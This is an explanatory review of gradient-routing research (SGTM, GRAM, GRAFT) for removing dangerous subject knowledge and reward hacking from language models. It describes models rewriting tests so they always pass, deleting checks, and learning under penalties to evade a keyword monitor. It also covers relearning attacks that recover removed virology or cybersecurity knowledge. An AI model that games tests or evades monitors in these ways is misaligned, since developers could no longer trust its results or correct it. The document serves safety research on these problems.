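Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia's classifier to give each article one topic. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens and became the forget data. A random 10% of the other articles served as retain data and the other 90% as unlabeled data. The researchers added no artificial labeling errors, because labels for whole articles already miss the biology in articles on other topics. The removable part of each block was again one of its 32 attention heads and 64 of its neurons, this time out of 4,096.

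The experiment compared SGTM with a weak filter, which dropped only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also dropped articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. All models trained for the same number of steps, so the models given filtered data trained on more text about the remaining subjects.

To make the losses easier to interpret, Shilov and colleagues converted them into compute. They trained four ordinary models with 34 to 254 million parameters and fitted a curve $\ell = \alpha C^{-\beta}$, which gives the loss $\ell$ for an amount of compute $C$. Their compute penalty is the share of compute that an ordinary model could save and still match the treated model's loss. Small penalties are close to the extra compute that the treated model would need to match the ordinary one, but large penalties understate it. At a penalty of 80%, the treated model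 would need about five times as much compute.

The table lists the penalties after deletion. The aim is a high penalty on biology. A negative penalty means the model did better than an ordinary model.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |

SGTM removed the most knowledge of biology. It kept more knowledge of neighboring subjects than the strict filter, which excluded articles about them from training, but much less than the weak filter. At any given loss on general or neighboring subjects, SGTM had a higher loss on biology than either filter. The higher loss was spread across many words, so a handful of extreme errors doesn't explain it. Shilov and colleagues found the same pattern when they used articles on the military and warfare as the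 forget data.

The benefit over filtering is still modest in this setting. Weak filtering left the model with about as much biology knowledge as an ordinary model trained with 5% of the compute, and SGTM lowered that to about 1%. The 1% figure is slightly extrapolated, since the smallest model used to fit the curve had nearly 2% of the largest one's compute. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that filtering might be practical here. They argue for SGTM because much larger models might learn a dangerous subject from the few documents that a filter misses.

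These results also don't show that a model has lost a dangerous ability. The models were too small to get meaningful scores on tests such as WMDP, so Shilov and colleagues relied on loss. They expect SGTM, like filtering, would not protect a model against a user who supplies the missing information in the prompt.

### What the masks cost

Shilov and colleagues put the penalty on general knowledge at 5% in their Wikipedia results but at 6% in the introduction. The appendix contains both figures, so the true value is probably about 5% to 6%. They attribute the penalty to the masking operations, but much of it may have a simpler cause. An ordinary model also learns general English from biology articles, which make up 3.7% of the text, and SGTM prevents most of the network from learning from them.

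SGTM loses much more performance on subjects close to biology. An ordinary model would match it on medicine, chemistry and the environment with 62% of the compute. For a developer who wants a good medical assistant without detailed biology, this figure is more relevant than the 5% for history, geography and culture, which makes the loss look too small.

The penalty on the material to keep was also larger in the bilingual experiment. With 1% of the Spanish unlabeled, SGTM's final loss on English was about equal to the filtered model's loss 80% of the way through its run, a penalty of roughly 20%. The filtered run was less than half as long because it skipped nearly all the Spanish.

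Shilov and colleagues ran several other routing variants on the Wikipedia task:

- **The 2024 method**, level with the weak filter at 20% of its training, had a penalty of roughly 80% relative to that filter.
- **Activation masking** switches the retain part off while the model processes forget data. It gave about the same balance between biology and other subjects as the weak filter, but needed more compute to reach a given point. Its penalty was smaller than that of the 2024 method.
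- **Looser versions of SGTM** let forget data update some shared weights, such as the outgoing weights of all neurons. They preserved general and neighboring knowledge better than standard SGTM, but removed less biology for a given loss on those subjects than standard SGTM or either filter.

The figures for the 2024 method and the bilingual model probably understate the gap, because they compare finished models with checkpoints from the middle of a longer run. A filtered run planned to end at that point would have lowered its learning rate by then and reached a better loss.

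SGTM also weakened the model's biology before anything was deleted. With the standard settings, the complete model had a biology penalty of 85%, meaning it did about as well on biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. SGTM had kept biology out of the retain part, but the removable part had failed to learn much of it. This is a serious problem for a developer who wants to keep the removable part and use it to monitor the concept, though it matters little to one who plans to delete it.

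Shilov and colleagues got better results with looser settings. They enlarged the removable part to 256 neurons per block and let forget data update the embeddings and the neurons' outgoing weights throughout the network. The complete model's biology penalty fell to 30%, and its general and neighboring knowledge was close to an ordinary model's. After they deleted the removable part, the biology penalty rose to 88%, compared with 95% for filtering. The looser settings got the removable part to hold biology, but they also left more biology in the rest of the network.

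### How quickly biology returns

For the relearning test, Shilov and colleagues trained all the weights of each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text. They counted the steps until the loss on biology was back at the level of an ordinary model. Each step contained about 260,000 tokens of biology.

| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
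| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |

The SGTM model took seven times as many fine-tuning steps to relearn biology as the RMU model, and the same number as the strictly filtered model. For the first 150 steps, its biology loss was higher than the strictly filtered model's.

SGTM had a higher loss on general knowledge than both filtered models, and a model that is worse at everything might also relearn more slowly. To check this, Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models from earlier in training, when they were slightly worse than SGTM on general knowledge. They used the weak-filter model after 8,500 of 9,689 steps and the strict-filter model after 8,000.

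In this fairer comparison, SGTM recovered in about as many steps as the weakly filtered model, so general degradation can explain SGTM's small lead over weak filtering in the first test. It can't explain the gap between SGTM and RMU, because the fully trained filtered models had better general knowledge than SGTM and still took more than six times as long as RMU to recover.

SGTM kept its lead over the strict filter for about the first 100 steps. Its biology loss fell faster than the weakly filtered model's at first, then the two curves met. Shilov and colleagues infer that SGTM had removed some of the biology only superficially, so the model relearned it quickly, and that most of the rest was as hard to relearn as if the model had never been trained on the biology articles.

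## Removable modules in models of up to five billion parameters

Selective gradient masking (SGTM) gives a model one removable part. A developer may want several, so that a vetted laboratory can get a model with detailed knowledge of virology, a security company can get one with detailed knowledge of cybersecurity, and everyone else can get one with neither. With data filtering, the developer has to train a separate model for each combination. Roland and colleagues designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) to produce all the combinations in one training run. Their largest model had 5 billion parameters, about 20 times as many as the largest SGTM model.

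### Which modules run and which learn

GRAM adds small groups of neurons to the feed-forward block in every layer, with one group, or module, per subject. The original block, called the core, always runs. If $E_1$ is the core and $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the modules, the layer computes

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if part $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. During training, the label on each batch of data sets these switches, so GRAM needs no learned router.

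| Batch | Parts that run | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Text on a labeled subject | Core and that subject's module | The module always, the general weights only some of the time |
| General text | Core, sometimes with one random module | Everything that runs |

The general weights are the core plus all the attention heads and embeddings. Roland and colleagues froze them for 70% of the batches on labeled subjects in the story experiments and for 50% in the main experiments on real text. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* simplifies this by describing the general weights as frozen whenever the model trains on text about those subjects. SGTM is stricter because labeled forget data never updates its retain part.

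Switching on a random module for some general batches trains the model to work with or without a module on. Otherwise, a module that has only run on virology papers may disturb the model's predictions on ordinary text, and a trusted user's model has to run with that module on.

After training, developers choose which modules to leave on and delete or switch off the rest.

### What a compute ratio means

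Roland and colleagues report most results as compute ratios. They train an ordinary model, the baseline, on all the data and measure its loss on each subject about 100 times along the way. To these measurements they fit a curve $L(s) = A(s+s_0)^{-\alpha}$, which gives the loss after $s$ steps. Inverting the curve turns any loss $\ell$ into a number of steps, and the compute ratio is

$$\text{CR} = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{model}})}{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{baseline}})}$$

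The baseline has a ratio of 1, and better models have higher ratios. A model with a ratio of 0.5 on virology predicts virology text about as well as the baseline did halfway through its training. On text that developers want to keep, a ratio of 0.95 corresponds to a compute penalty of 5%. Shilov and colleagues fitted their curve across model sizes, so the figures from the two papers are only roughly comparable.

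Loss falls slowly late in training, so a small difference in loss can correspond to a lot of compute. For example, if loss fell in proportion to $s^{-0.1}$, a loss 7% above the baseline's would give a ratio of about 0.5, since $1.07^{-10} \approx 0.51$. A ratio of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that half the knowledge is gone. Even a model that never trained on virology papers will score above 0, because grammar and general science help it predict them, so it is more useful to compare the ratio with a filtered model's.

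### Switching story topics on and off

The smallest test used a model with 26 million parameters and 2 million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. For comparison, Roland and colleagues trained five filtered models, one on only the 44 general topics and four on the general topics plus one of the others. The table gives the compute ratio they report for each model on the topic in question.

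| Topic | Filtering, topic included | Filtering, general topics only | GRAM, module on | GRAM, all modules off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| Alien encounters | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Cultural traditions | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Bygone eras | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

GRAM came close to the filtered models on every topic, but the module made almost no difference on bygone eras. Filtering didn't remove much there either, presumably because stories set in the past share most of their content with other stories.

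One sample story begins with a boy named Samuel waking before dawn to a whirring sound. He finds a small alien outside when the module for alien encounters is on, but sees tiny robots working in the fields when it is off. The text stays coherent without the repair training that the 2024 method needed after deletion.

Roland and colleagues also used the stories to test how often to freeze the general weights. Always freezing them on labeled topics gave a ratio of 0.69 on removed topics and 0.90 on general text, while never freezing them gave 0.89 and 0.97. Freezing them less often therefore gives a better model but makes removal less effective.

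Training with random modules also had a clear effect. Without them, the ratio on general text was 0.98 with all modules off but 0.87 with one on. When a random module ran on 40 to 80% of general batches, both ratios were about 0.93. When one ran on every general batch, the core came to depend on the modules, and the ratio with all modules off fell to 0.79.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

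The main experiment trained models with 800 million parameters on about 16 billion tokens of general web text, code and scientific papers. Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code each had a module and about 40 million tokens of data. Lisp, a rarely used programming language, stood in for a company's private code. The general data included papers from other fields, so the models could learn the format of a scientific paper without data on these four subjects. Each module had 640 neurons per layer, compared with 6,400 in the core.

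Besides filtering, Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with two methods that take less compute. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes each weight matrix $W$ of a finished model, trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, and adds their product to get $W + BA$. The researchers started from a model trained only on general data and trained a separate set of these thin matrices, called an adapter, for each subject. Each adapter had as many parameters as a GRAM module. MaxEnt, an unlearning method, trains a finished model to give every possible token equal probability on the data it should forget.

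The table averages compute ratios over five versions of each model, one with none of the four subjects and four with one subject each. The last column shows results after the researchers trained each model further on the removed subjects.

| Method | General text | Kept subjects | Removed subjects | Removed subjects after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
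| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| LoRA | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

GRAM removed about as much as filtering did, with a fifth of the training compute. Its penalty on general text was about 4%, though the uncertainty over three runs is as large as the difference between its penalty and filtering's. To account for GRAM's extra neurons, the researchers shortened its training so that its total compute equaled the baseline's.

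GRAM also did better than filtering on the subjects it kept. Roland and colleagues attribute this to transfer between the four subjects, because each filtered model trained on at most one of them. But when training GRAM, they sampled the special subjects at three to four times their share of the data, which may explain part of the lead.

Results varied widely around the averages, depending on the subject removed. In the version that kept only virology, GRAM's ratio was 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. The last figure means that the model predicted security papers as well as the baseline did about three-quarters of the way through training, so it had probably kept much of the knowledge needed to understand them. With only its virology adapter on, the LoRA model had never trained on the labeled security papers, yet it still scored 0.72 on them. General code and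 papers evidently contain much of the same material, so the cause isn't a leak in GRAM. Anthropic calls this entanglement a deeper open problem for both filtering and GRAM.

A module can also run at partial strength. As the researchers increased its weight from 0 to 1, the ratio on its subject rose steadily to about 1, while the ratio on general text hardly changed.

### How well removal survives further training

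In the relearning test, the researchers trained each model on 512 passages (about half a million tokens) from each removed subject. They repeated the passages up to 200 times and kept the best result. MaxEnt lost nearly all its effect, so it had mostly suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it. GRAM's ratio rose by 0.09 and filtering's by 0.05. Roland and colleagues describe these two as about equally robust, which is fair compared with MaxEnt, but GRAM recovered somewhat more of the knowledge, possibly because half of the batches on these subjects had also updated its general weights.

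This is a weak attack. The relearning tests of SGTM and of filtering in earlier work used over a hundred times as much text on the removed subject. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with far more data to recover part of the ability, even from a filtered model. Glarou and Jaggi showed that models can be made more robust than filtering makes them.

### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

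Roland and colleagues used GRAM to train models of seven sizes to see how the method behaves as models grow. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, close to the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed compute budget, and kept the amount of data on the special subjects at 1% of the general data. The table shows average compute ratios on the three subjects other than virology, which these models kept.

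| Parameters | Filtering | GRAM | Filtering after relearning | GRAM after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 200 million | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 2 billion | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The larger the model, the further it fell behind a baseline of the same size on removed subjects. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and its ratio on general text was at most about 0.03 lower. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve on any subject mostly by learning language in general, while large models also learn material specific to the subject, which a filtered model misses.

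These figures are relative. Roland and colleagues point out that, in absolute terms, the larger models are still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. The danger from a specific ability, such as explaining a particular laboratory procedure, could therefore grow with model size even as the ratio falls.

The improvement after relearning is also less impressive than it looks, because the attacker always had half a million tokens per subject while the training data grew about a hundredfold. The attacker's data was about 22% of the baseline's data on each subject at the smallest model size and 0.2% at the largest. An attacker whose data grew with the model might do just as well against a large model as against a small one.

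The result at 5 billion parameters comes from a single run with a different training procedure. GRAM's ratio on virology, the subject it kept, jumped to 1.51. Roland and colleagues trace this to gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients of several small batches before changing the weights. In the smaller models, gradients from general text had diluted the modules' updates, and the researchers had compensated by sampling the special subjects more often. For the largest model, they fixed the dilution but kept the extra sampling.

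A test at 200 million parameters supports this explanation. Without extra sampling, the fix raised the ratio on kept subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the ratio on removed subjects almost unchanged. So the anomaly is probably weak evidence about removal, but it means the largest model isn't a clean continuation of the trend.

### When LoRA is as good, and when it isn't

With complete labels, LoRA is competitive with GRAM. In the main experiment, it removed slightly more and resisted relearning slightly better, and its ratios on general text and kept subjects were nearly the same. An earlier abstract by Roland and colleagues reported that their method preserved capabilities better than LoRA. The July 2026 version, which trains LoRA on an optimized mix of data, reports that the two methods preserved them equally well.

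LoRA is also simpler to use. The base model stays frozen, so a developer can add a subject later without repeating pretraining, whereas GRAM requires pretraining from scratch. Jin and colleagues avoid this restriction by moving knowledge into removable experts after pretraining.

The kind of removable module seems to matter little. When Roland and colleagues built GRAM from LoRA adapters and, conversely, fine-tuned small groups of neurons on top of a frozen model, both at 100 million parameters, the results depended on the training procedure and hardly on the kind of module. They note that their experiments favor LoRA, since there was little data on each subject and adapters may lack the capacity to learn from much more.

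The two methods' results diverged when the researchers switched on all four modules or adapters at once, a combination not used in training for either method. GRAM's ratio on virology fell from 0.99 with only the virology module on to 0.95 with all four on, while LoRA's fell from 0.95 to 0.78. If such combinations work, one GRAM run can replace 16 filtered models instead of five.

But GRAM's ratio on general text fell from 0.96 with only the virology module on to 0.90 with all four modules on, so the user with the most access would get the version with the weakest general performance. LoRA's ratio on general text fell much further, to 0.76.

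GRAM also did better with incomplete labels. Roland and colleagues tested this on models with 400 million parameters by removing the labels from half the data. To get good results, they also had to shrink each GRAM module from 10% to 1.25% of the size of an ordinary feed-forward block. On unlabeled batches, every part of the GRAM model ran and learned, as in SGTM, while filtering and LoRA treated these batches as general text.

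| Method, half the labels missing | General text | Removed subjects | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| LoRA | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Roland and colleagues attribute GRAM's lead to absorption but didn't test that explanation directly. Relearning erased much of the lead, shrinking the gap between GRAM's ratio on removed subjects and filtering's higher ratio from 0.25 to 0.09. Some of the knowledge from unlabeled text had apparently stayed in the general weights, where a little training could bring it back.

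### What remains untested

A random half of the virology papers were unlabeled, so they resembled the labeled ones. A real classifier makes systematic mistakes. For example, it may catch virology papers but miss a discussion of viruses in a farming manual, and a module trained on papers may not absorb that discussion. Roland and colleagues list systematic label errors as an open problem.

How to instruction-tune a GRAM model, or train it to follow requests after pretraining, is also an open question. Such training could strengthen or weaken the separation. Until someone tests this, there is no evidence that a subject stays in its module when a developer keeps the module and continues training.

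As with SGTM, all the main measurements are losses on text, not tests of dangerous abilities. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, hasn't used GRAM in any of its Claude models and isn't sure it ever will.

GRAM's labels also came from the source of each document, such as an archive of biomedical papers. There is no archive of text that teaches a model to cheat on tests, so localizing a goal this way would require another way to label documents.

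### Could a capable model re-derive what developers removed?

A commenter on the post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models can learn continually and work out missing knowledge for themselves. Some evidence supports this concern. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information that a search tool or a user put into the prompt. *UnUnlearning* (2024) argues that even perfect removal would not prevent this, because a model can learn a subject from its prompt without ever having trained on it.

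A model may not even need the prompt. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether language models can infer a fact that no single training document states. In one experiment, a model fine-tuned on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities could identify the city as Paris. Such inference was unreliable, particularly when smaller models had to learn complex structures.

A reply in the discussion accepts the premise but argues that removal still helps. According to the reply, the same objection applies to filtering, and a model that needs millions of tokens of virology in its prompt before it can answer costs an attacker more to use than one that already has the knowledge. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can also monitor prompts for this material and intervene before the model gives dangerous instructions.

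The argument about cost holds for any model, but monitoring prompts works only while the developer controls access. Roland and colleagues also suggest deleting modules before publishing a model's weights, and once the weights are public, nobody can monitor the prompts. Monitoring is also less useful if the model reaches the answer by reasoning from harmless facts.

How much protection remains probably depends on the subject. A model that can run code can test attacks on software and learn from the results, so it may be able to rebuild missing cybersecurity knowledge fairly easily. Much of virology rests on laboratory results that a model cannot derive by reasoning, although it could look many of them up if it had access to a search engine.

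## Routing reward hacking into a removable adapter

Developers who want to localize a tendency to cheat can use examples that the model produces during reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a reward function scores each attempt, and updates make high-scoring attempts more likely. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the developers didn't intend, such as rewriting the test instead of solving the problem. A monitor, such as a keyword search or another language model, can label hacking attempts as they appear. GRAFT, a method from October 2026, uses these labels to control where in the network the model learns to hack. It is the closest gradient routing has come to localizing what a language model pursues. The idea goes back to a much smaller experiment in the 2024 paper.

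### Two destinations in a gridworld

Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to move around a 5-by-5 grid. One random square held a diamond and another held a ghost, and an episode ended when the agent reached either one or after 32 moves. The researchers wanted the agent to go to the diamond. In each episode, they supervised each of these two squares with a fixed probability. If the agent ended on an unsupervised square, the training process recorded only that it had reached one of the two. The agent could see which squares were supervised, so it could learn to behave well under supervision and not otherwise.

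The network had two experts and a gate $\Gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that mixed their outputs for each state $s$:

$$\text{output}(s) = \Gamma(s)\,E_{\text{diamond}}(s) + (1-\Gamma(s))\,E_{\text{ghost}}(s)$$

Reaching either square earned a reward of 1. When the researchers knew which square the agent had reached, they trained only the matching expert of the two and added a loss term that trained the gate to favor it. In all other episodes, they trained the gate and both experts normally. After training, they fixed the gate at 1 so that only the diamond expert controlled the agent.

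The resulting agent was useful with only 1% supervision. With 5%, it performed about as well as the other methods did with 30%. One of those methods penalized the agent for reaching a supervised ghost, and the agent learned to go to the ghost whenever the ghost was unsupervised and closer than the diamond. Another method used only the labeled episodes, and below 40% supervision it never found the best strategy, however long it trained.

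After the researchers removed the ghost expert, the agent almost never headed for the ghost. But it hadn't been taught to avoid the ghost, so it still walked onto the ghost's square if that was on the shortest path to the diamond. The gate was also essential. When the researchers mixed the experts equally instead, the experts began to specialize early in training, but on average the specialization faded later.

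### How GRAFT works

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, brought this idea to language models. GRAFT stands for gradient routing adapter fine-tuning. It freezes a pretrained model and adds two equally large groups of neurons to every feed-forward block. One group is the kept adapter $g_K$ and the other is the removable adapter $g_R$, so the block computes

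$$\text{output}(x) = \text{MLP}(x) + g_K(x) + g_R(x)$$

where MLP is the original feed-forward block. Both adapters initially output zero, so the model starts out unchanged. Training then repeats the first four of these steps:

1. With both adapters on, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and the reward function scores them.
2. The monitor flags the attempts it recognizes as hacks. Their rewards stay the same.
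3. Unflagged attempts update both adapters. Flagged attempts update only the removable one, with twice the usual strength.
4. In a separate practice environment, the model works with only the kept adapter on, and only that adapter learns.
5. At the end, the developers delete the removable adapter.

The doubling in step 3 keeps the monitor from acting as a hidden penalty. A flagged attempt changes one adapter and an unflagged attempt changes two, so without the doubling, training would reinforce detected hacks about half as strongly as undetected ones. The model would then have an incentive to find hacks that the monitor misses.

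Ward and colleagues also had to change how the reinforcement learning algorithm compares attempts. The algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), normally subtracts the average reward of all attempts at the same problem. GRAFT leaves flagged attempts out of the average. For attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$, the strength and direction of the update depend on the advantage

$$\hat{a}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_{\text{unflagged}})}{\text{std}(r_{\text{all}})}$$

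Suppose a flagged hack and an honest solution each earn 1, while two failed attempts earn 0. With the usual average of 0.5, the numerators for the three unflagged attempts are 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. They add up to −0.5, so on balance training would make the kept adapter less likely to produce these attempts. If the average excludes the flagged hack, it is 1/3, and the numerators are 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3, which add up to zero.

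Ward and colleagues call the practice environment the anchor environment. It trains the kept adapter to work alone, as the retain data does in SGTM. Ideally, it resembles the main environment but offers no way to hack the reward. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that such an environment may be hard to obtain.

### A number puzzle with an editable test

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on a number puzzle. Given 44, 19 and 35, for instance, the model has to reach 98 with basic arithmetic, using each number exactly once. It returns one file with its solution and another with its copy of the test, and it earns the full reward if the solution passes that copy. The model can cheat by writing a test that always passes, by deleting the check that it used each number once, or by substituting an easier problem. The monitor caught every test that always passes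 and no other hack.

For practice, the model solved programming exercises from the website LeetCode. The table shows how often it cheated on the puzzle.

| Model | Attempts that cheat |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | more than half |
| Penalty for flagged attempts | about 26% |
| GRAFT without routing, one adapter deleted | about 22% |
| GRAFT, both adapters on | up to 38% |
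| GRAFT, removable adapter deleted | 1.6% |

With the penalty, the model stopped writing tests that always pass and deleted the number check instead. The monitor couldn't detect this, so a developer might have concluded that the model was honest. Without routing, GRAFT updated both adapters on every attempt, and the model still cheated often after the removable adapter was deleted, so deleting half of the new weights isn't enough by itself.

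GRAFT also made the model better at the puzzle. On a version where cheating was impossible, Ward and colleagues report an improvement of about 16 percentage points over the starting model, but the solve rates in their appendix, 79.2% and 60.2%, differ by 19 points. Training without routing improved the model about as much, so routing accounts for the drop in cheating but not for the better solutions. The practice environment made no significant difference on this task. Without it, the model solved 77.8% of the puzzles and cheated in 0.4% of attempts.

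GRAFT's advantage also depended on how many problems allowed cheating. When only half of them allowed it, inoculation prompting worked as well as GRAFT. This simpler method instructs the model to cheat during training and drops the instruction afterwards.

### Six toy environments

Ward and colleagues then trained a model with 135 million parameters in six simpler environments. In one of them, the model answers questions about household objects, such as what color a banana is. A correct answer earns 1 point, and on questions about color, each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite" earns another 0.1. The monitor flags all of these words except "indeed". When trained with a penalty for flagged answers, the model learned to use "indeed" consistently.

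In all six environments, GRAFT led to less hacking than any other method tested, and the final model did better on the intended task than the starting model. With both adapters on, the model used detectable and undetectable hacks alike, so it hadn't learned to evade the monitor. Deleting one adapter removed both kinds of hack, even though the monitor had labeled only the detectable ones.

However, the kept adapter was still trained with some penalties. A fifth of all attempts were practice for this adapter in the same environment as the main training, where flagged attempts lost 2 points. The toy results therefore come from routing combined with a small amount of the usual penalty. Without any practice, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two environments and below the starting model's in a third environment.

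The researchers also made the monitor less reliable, so that it flagged only 50%, 25% or 10% of the hacks it could detect. In each case, GRAFT still led to less hacking than the penalty did, but often to worse performance on the task.

### A 32-billion-parameter model trained on recorded attempts

The largest experiment used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate recorded examples. The examples came from stronger models working on programming tasks in a computer terminal, and half of the examples contained reward hacking. Ward and colleagues labeled a random fifth of the hacks and left the rest unlabeled among the honest examples. They trained Qwen3-32B on this data and tested it on 99 new tasks whose grading could be tricked.

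In one test, the prompt told the model to trick the grading. The untrained model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each did so on about 30% of tasks. The model trained using GRAFT without routing did so on about 80%. The GRAFT model never did, and it solved as many tasks honestly as the filtered model. Without the instruction, most methods, including GRAFT without routing, led to hacking on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and GRAFT without routing solved more tasks than GRAFT.

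Ward and colleagues trained only one model per method, so another training run might turn out differently. For the model they tested, zero hacks in 99 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. But the gap of 80 percentage points between the routed and unrouted versions is too large to come from the choice of test tasks alone.

The GRAFT model hacked less than a model that had never trained on any hacks, so removing what it had learned about hacking can't fully explain the result. The kept adapter may have learned to counteract the removable one. On honest examples, the removable adapter would have pushed the model toward hacking, and the kept adapter would have had to push the other way. After the removable adapter was deleted, only the push toward honesty would remain. Nobody has tested this explanation. Ward and colleagues point out that it may not be desirable for a model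 to refuse to look for loopholes when a user asks it to.

### Was the hacking confined, or never learned?

The kept adapter learns from every hack that the monitor misses, so something must limit how much hacking it picks up. Ward and colleagues propose three mechanisms:

- **Preempted exploration.** Once detected hacks earn the model a high reward, undetected ones offer little extra. The model rarely tries them, so training has few of them to reinforce.
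- **Inoculation.** The removable adapter, having learned from detected hacks, makes undetected ones likely too. Examples of them then cause only small updates.
- **Absorption.** The removable adapter already contains features related to hacking, so it takes a larger share of each update and leaves less for the kept adapter.

This meaning of absorption is narrower than the 2024 paper's, which also included the smaller updates that Ward and colleagues call inoculation.

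To see how the mechanisms differ, suppose a model has a 5% chance of using an undetected hack, and training raises that to 95%. In log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the rise is from −2.94 to 2.94. Suppose also that the two adapters' contributions to the log-odds add up. The chance of using the hack after one adapter is deleted then depends on how much of the rise came from the adapter that was kept.

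| During training | Chance of the hack after deletion |
|---|---|
| The adapters share the whole rise equally | 50% |
| Inoculation: the removable adapter first raises the chance to 50% by learning from detected hacks, then both share the rest equally | 19% |
| Inoculation and absorption: the same, but the kept adapter takes only a tenth of the rest | 7% |
| Preempted exploration: the model never tries the hack | 5% |

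Preempted exploration gives the best result in this example, but it isn't localization. It seems to be what happened with the number puzzle, where the model wrote tests that always pass and never adopted the undetected hacks. GRAFT confined the detected hack to the removable adapter, but the kept adapter was free of the undetected ones because the model had never learned them. In that case, the protection would last only as long as the detected hack kept earning reward. If developers fixed that loophole during training, the model could earn reward by finding others.

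Preempted exploration can't explain the 32-billion-parameter result, because in supervised training the examples are fixed in advance. It also can't explain the results in the toy environments where the model kept using undetected hacks throughout training. Those experiments are better evidence that GRAFT confines hacks that the monitor misses.

Inoculation has some independent support. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, first trained an adapter on only the unwanted trait. They then froze it, attached it while a new adapter learned the actual task, and discarded it afterward. In one experiment, a new adapter trained on French text in a letter-shifting cipher learned to produce ordinary French without reliably learning the cipher. The loss at the start of training was lower with the frozen adapter attached, which fits the idea that it leaves the new adapter less to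 learn.

Riché and colleagues also found that, after inoculation prompting, prompts that resembled the training instruction, or even negated it, could bring back the unwanted trait. The basic version of their adapters left fewer and weaker triggers of this kind, but versions that preserved more of the wanted trait left more than the basic one. The 32-billion-parameter experiment tests GRAFT for such triggers with only one prompt, the hacking instruction.

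GRAFT beat a frozen inoculation adapter in that experiment. Ward and colleagues take this as a sign that inoculation by a fixed adapter isn't the full explanation. But the difference may not come from absorption, because GRAFT's removable adapter keeps learning throughout training and so may provide better inoculation.

Their direct evidence for absorption is weak, as they acknowledge. In exploratory toy experiments, the sizes of the gradients didn't differ clearly between the two adapters, unlike in the bilingual model of Shilov and colleagues. However, LoRA adapters separated hacking from other behavior less well than groups of neurons did, which fits with absorption. Two LoRA adapters add their changes to the same weight matrix, giving $W + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2$. If both changes were unrestricted matrices, the loss would have the same derivative with respect to each, so every unflagged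 attempt would update them identically and neither could take a larger share of the update. Separate groups of neurons have their own activations, so their updates can differ.

### Where GRAFT fails

GRAFT often led to worse performance on the intended task than a simple penalty did. Honest attempts update both adapters, so some useful skills may end up in the removable one and be lost when that adapter is deleted. This may be why the deletion lowered performance by 3 to 7 points in some tests on other programming tasks.

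Training can also produce a model that only hacks. In a toy sorting task, the model could earn reward by copying the list without sorting it. Copying earned nothing on some prompts, which the original task marked clearly. When Ward and colleagues made those prompts harder to tell apart from the rest, the model copied every list. It then produced no correctly sorted lists for training to reinforce, and GRAFT couldn't help because it doesn't change the rewards. Penalties did slightly better because they lowered the reward for copying.

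In other cases, what the removable adapter learns from detected hacks doesn't carry over to undetected ones. In a toy addition task, the monitor originally flagged answers containing "indeed" and missed those that used only the other rewarded words. When the researchers swapped which hacks the monitor could detect, the final model hacked about 60% of the time. The same swap caused little trouble in two other environments, where the monitor still caught a substantial share of the hacks. Developers can't easily check whether their own monitor catches a substantial share, because they don't know how many hacks it misses.

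Ward and colleagues chose environments in which penalties teach the model to evade the monitor, and they didn't measure how often this happens in real training. Their reinforcement learning experiments also used simple rules as monitors, whereas developers would probably use language models, whose mistakes are harder to predict.

### Why a goal is harder to confine than a subject

Earlier routing experiments removed topics such as biology, whereas GRAFT removes a behavior. Removing a goal would be a further step, because the same goal can lead to different behavior in different situations.

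| | Subject | Behavior | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Virology | Writing a test that always passes | Getting a high score by any means |
| What labels mark | Text on the subject | Attempts that show the behavior | Only behavior that may come from the goal |
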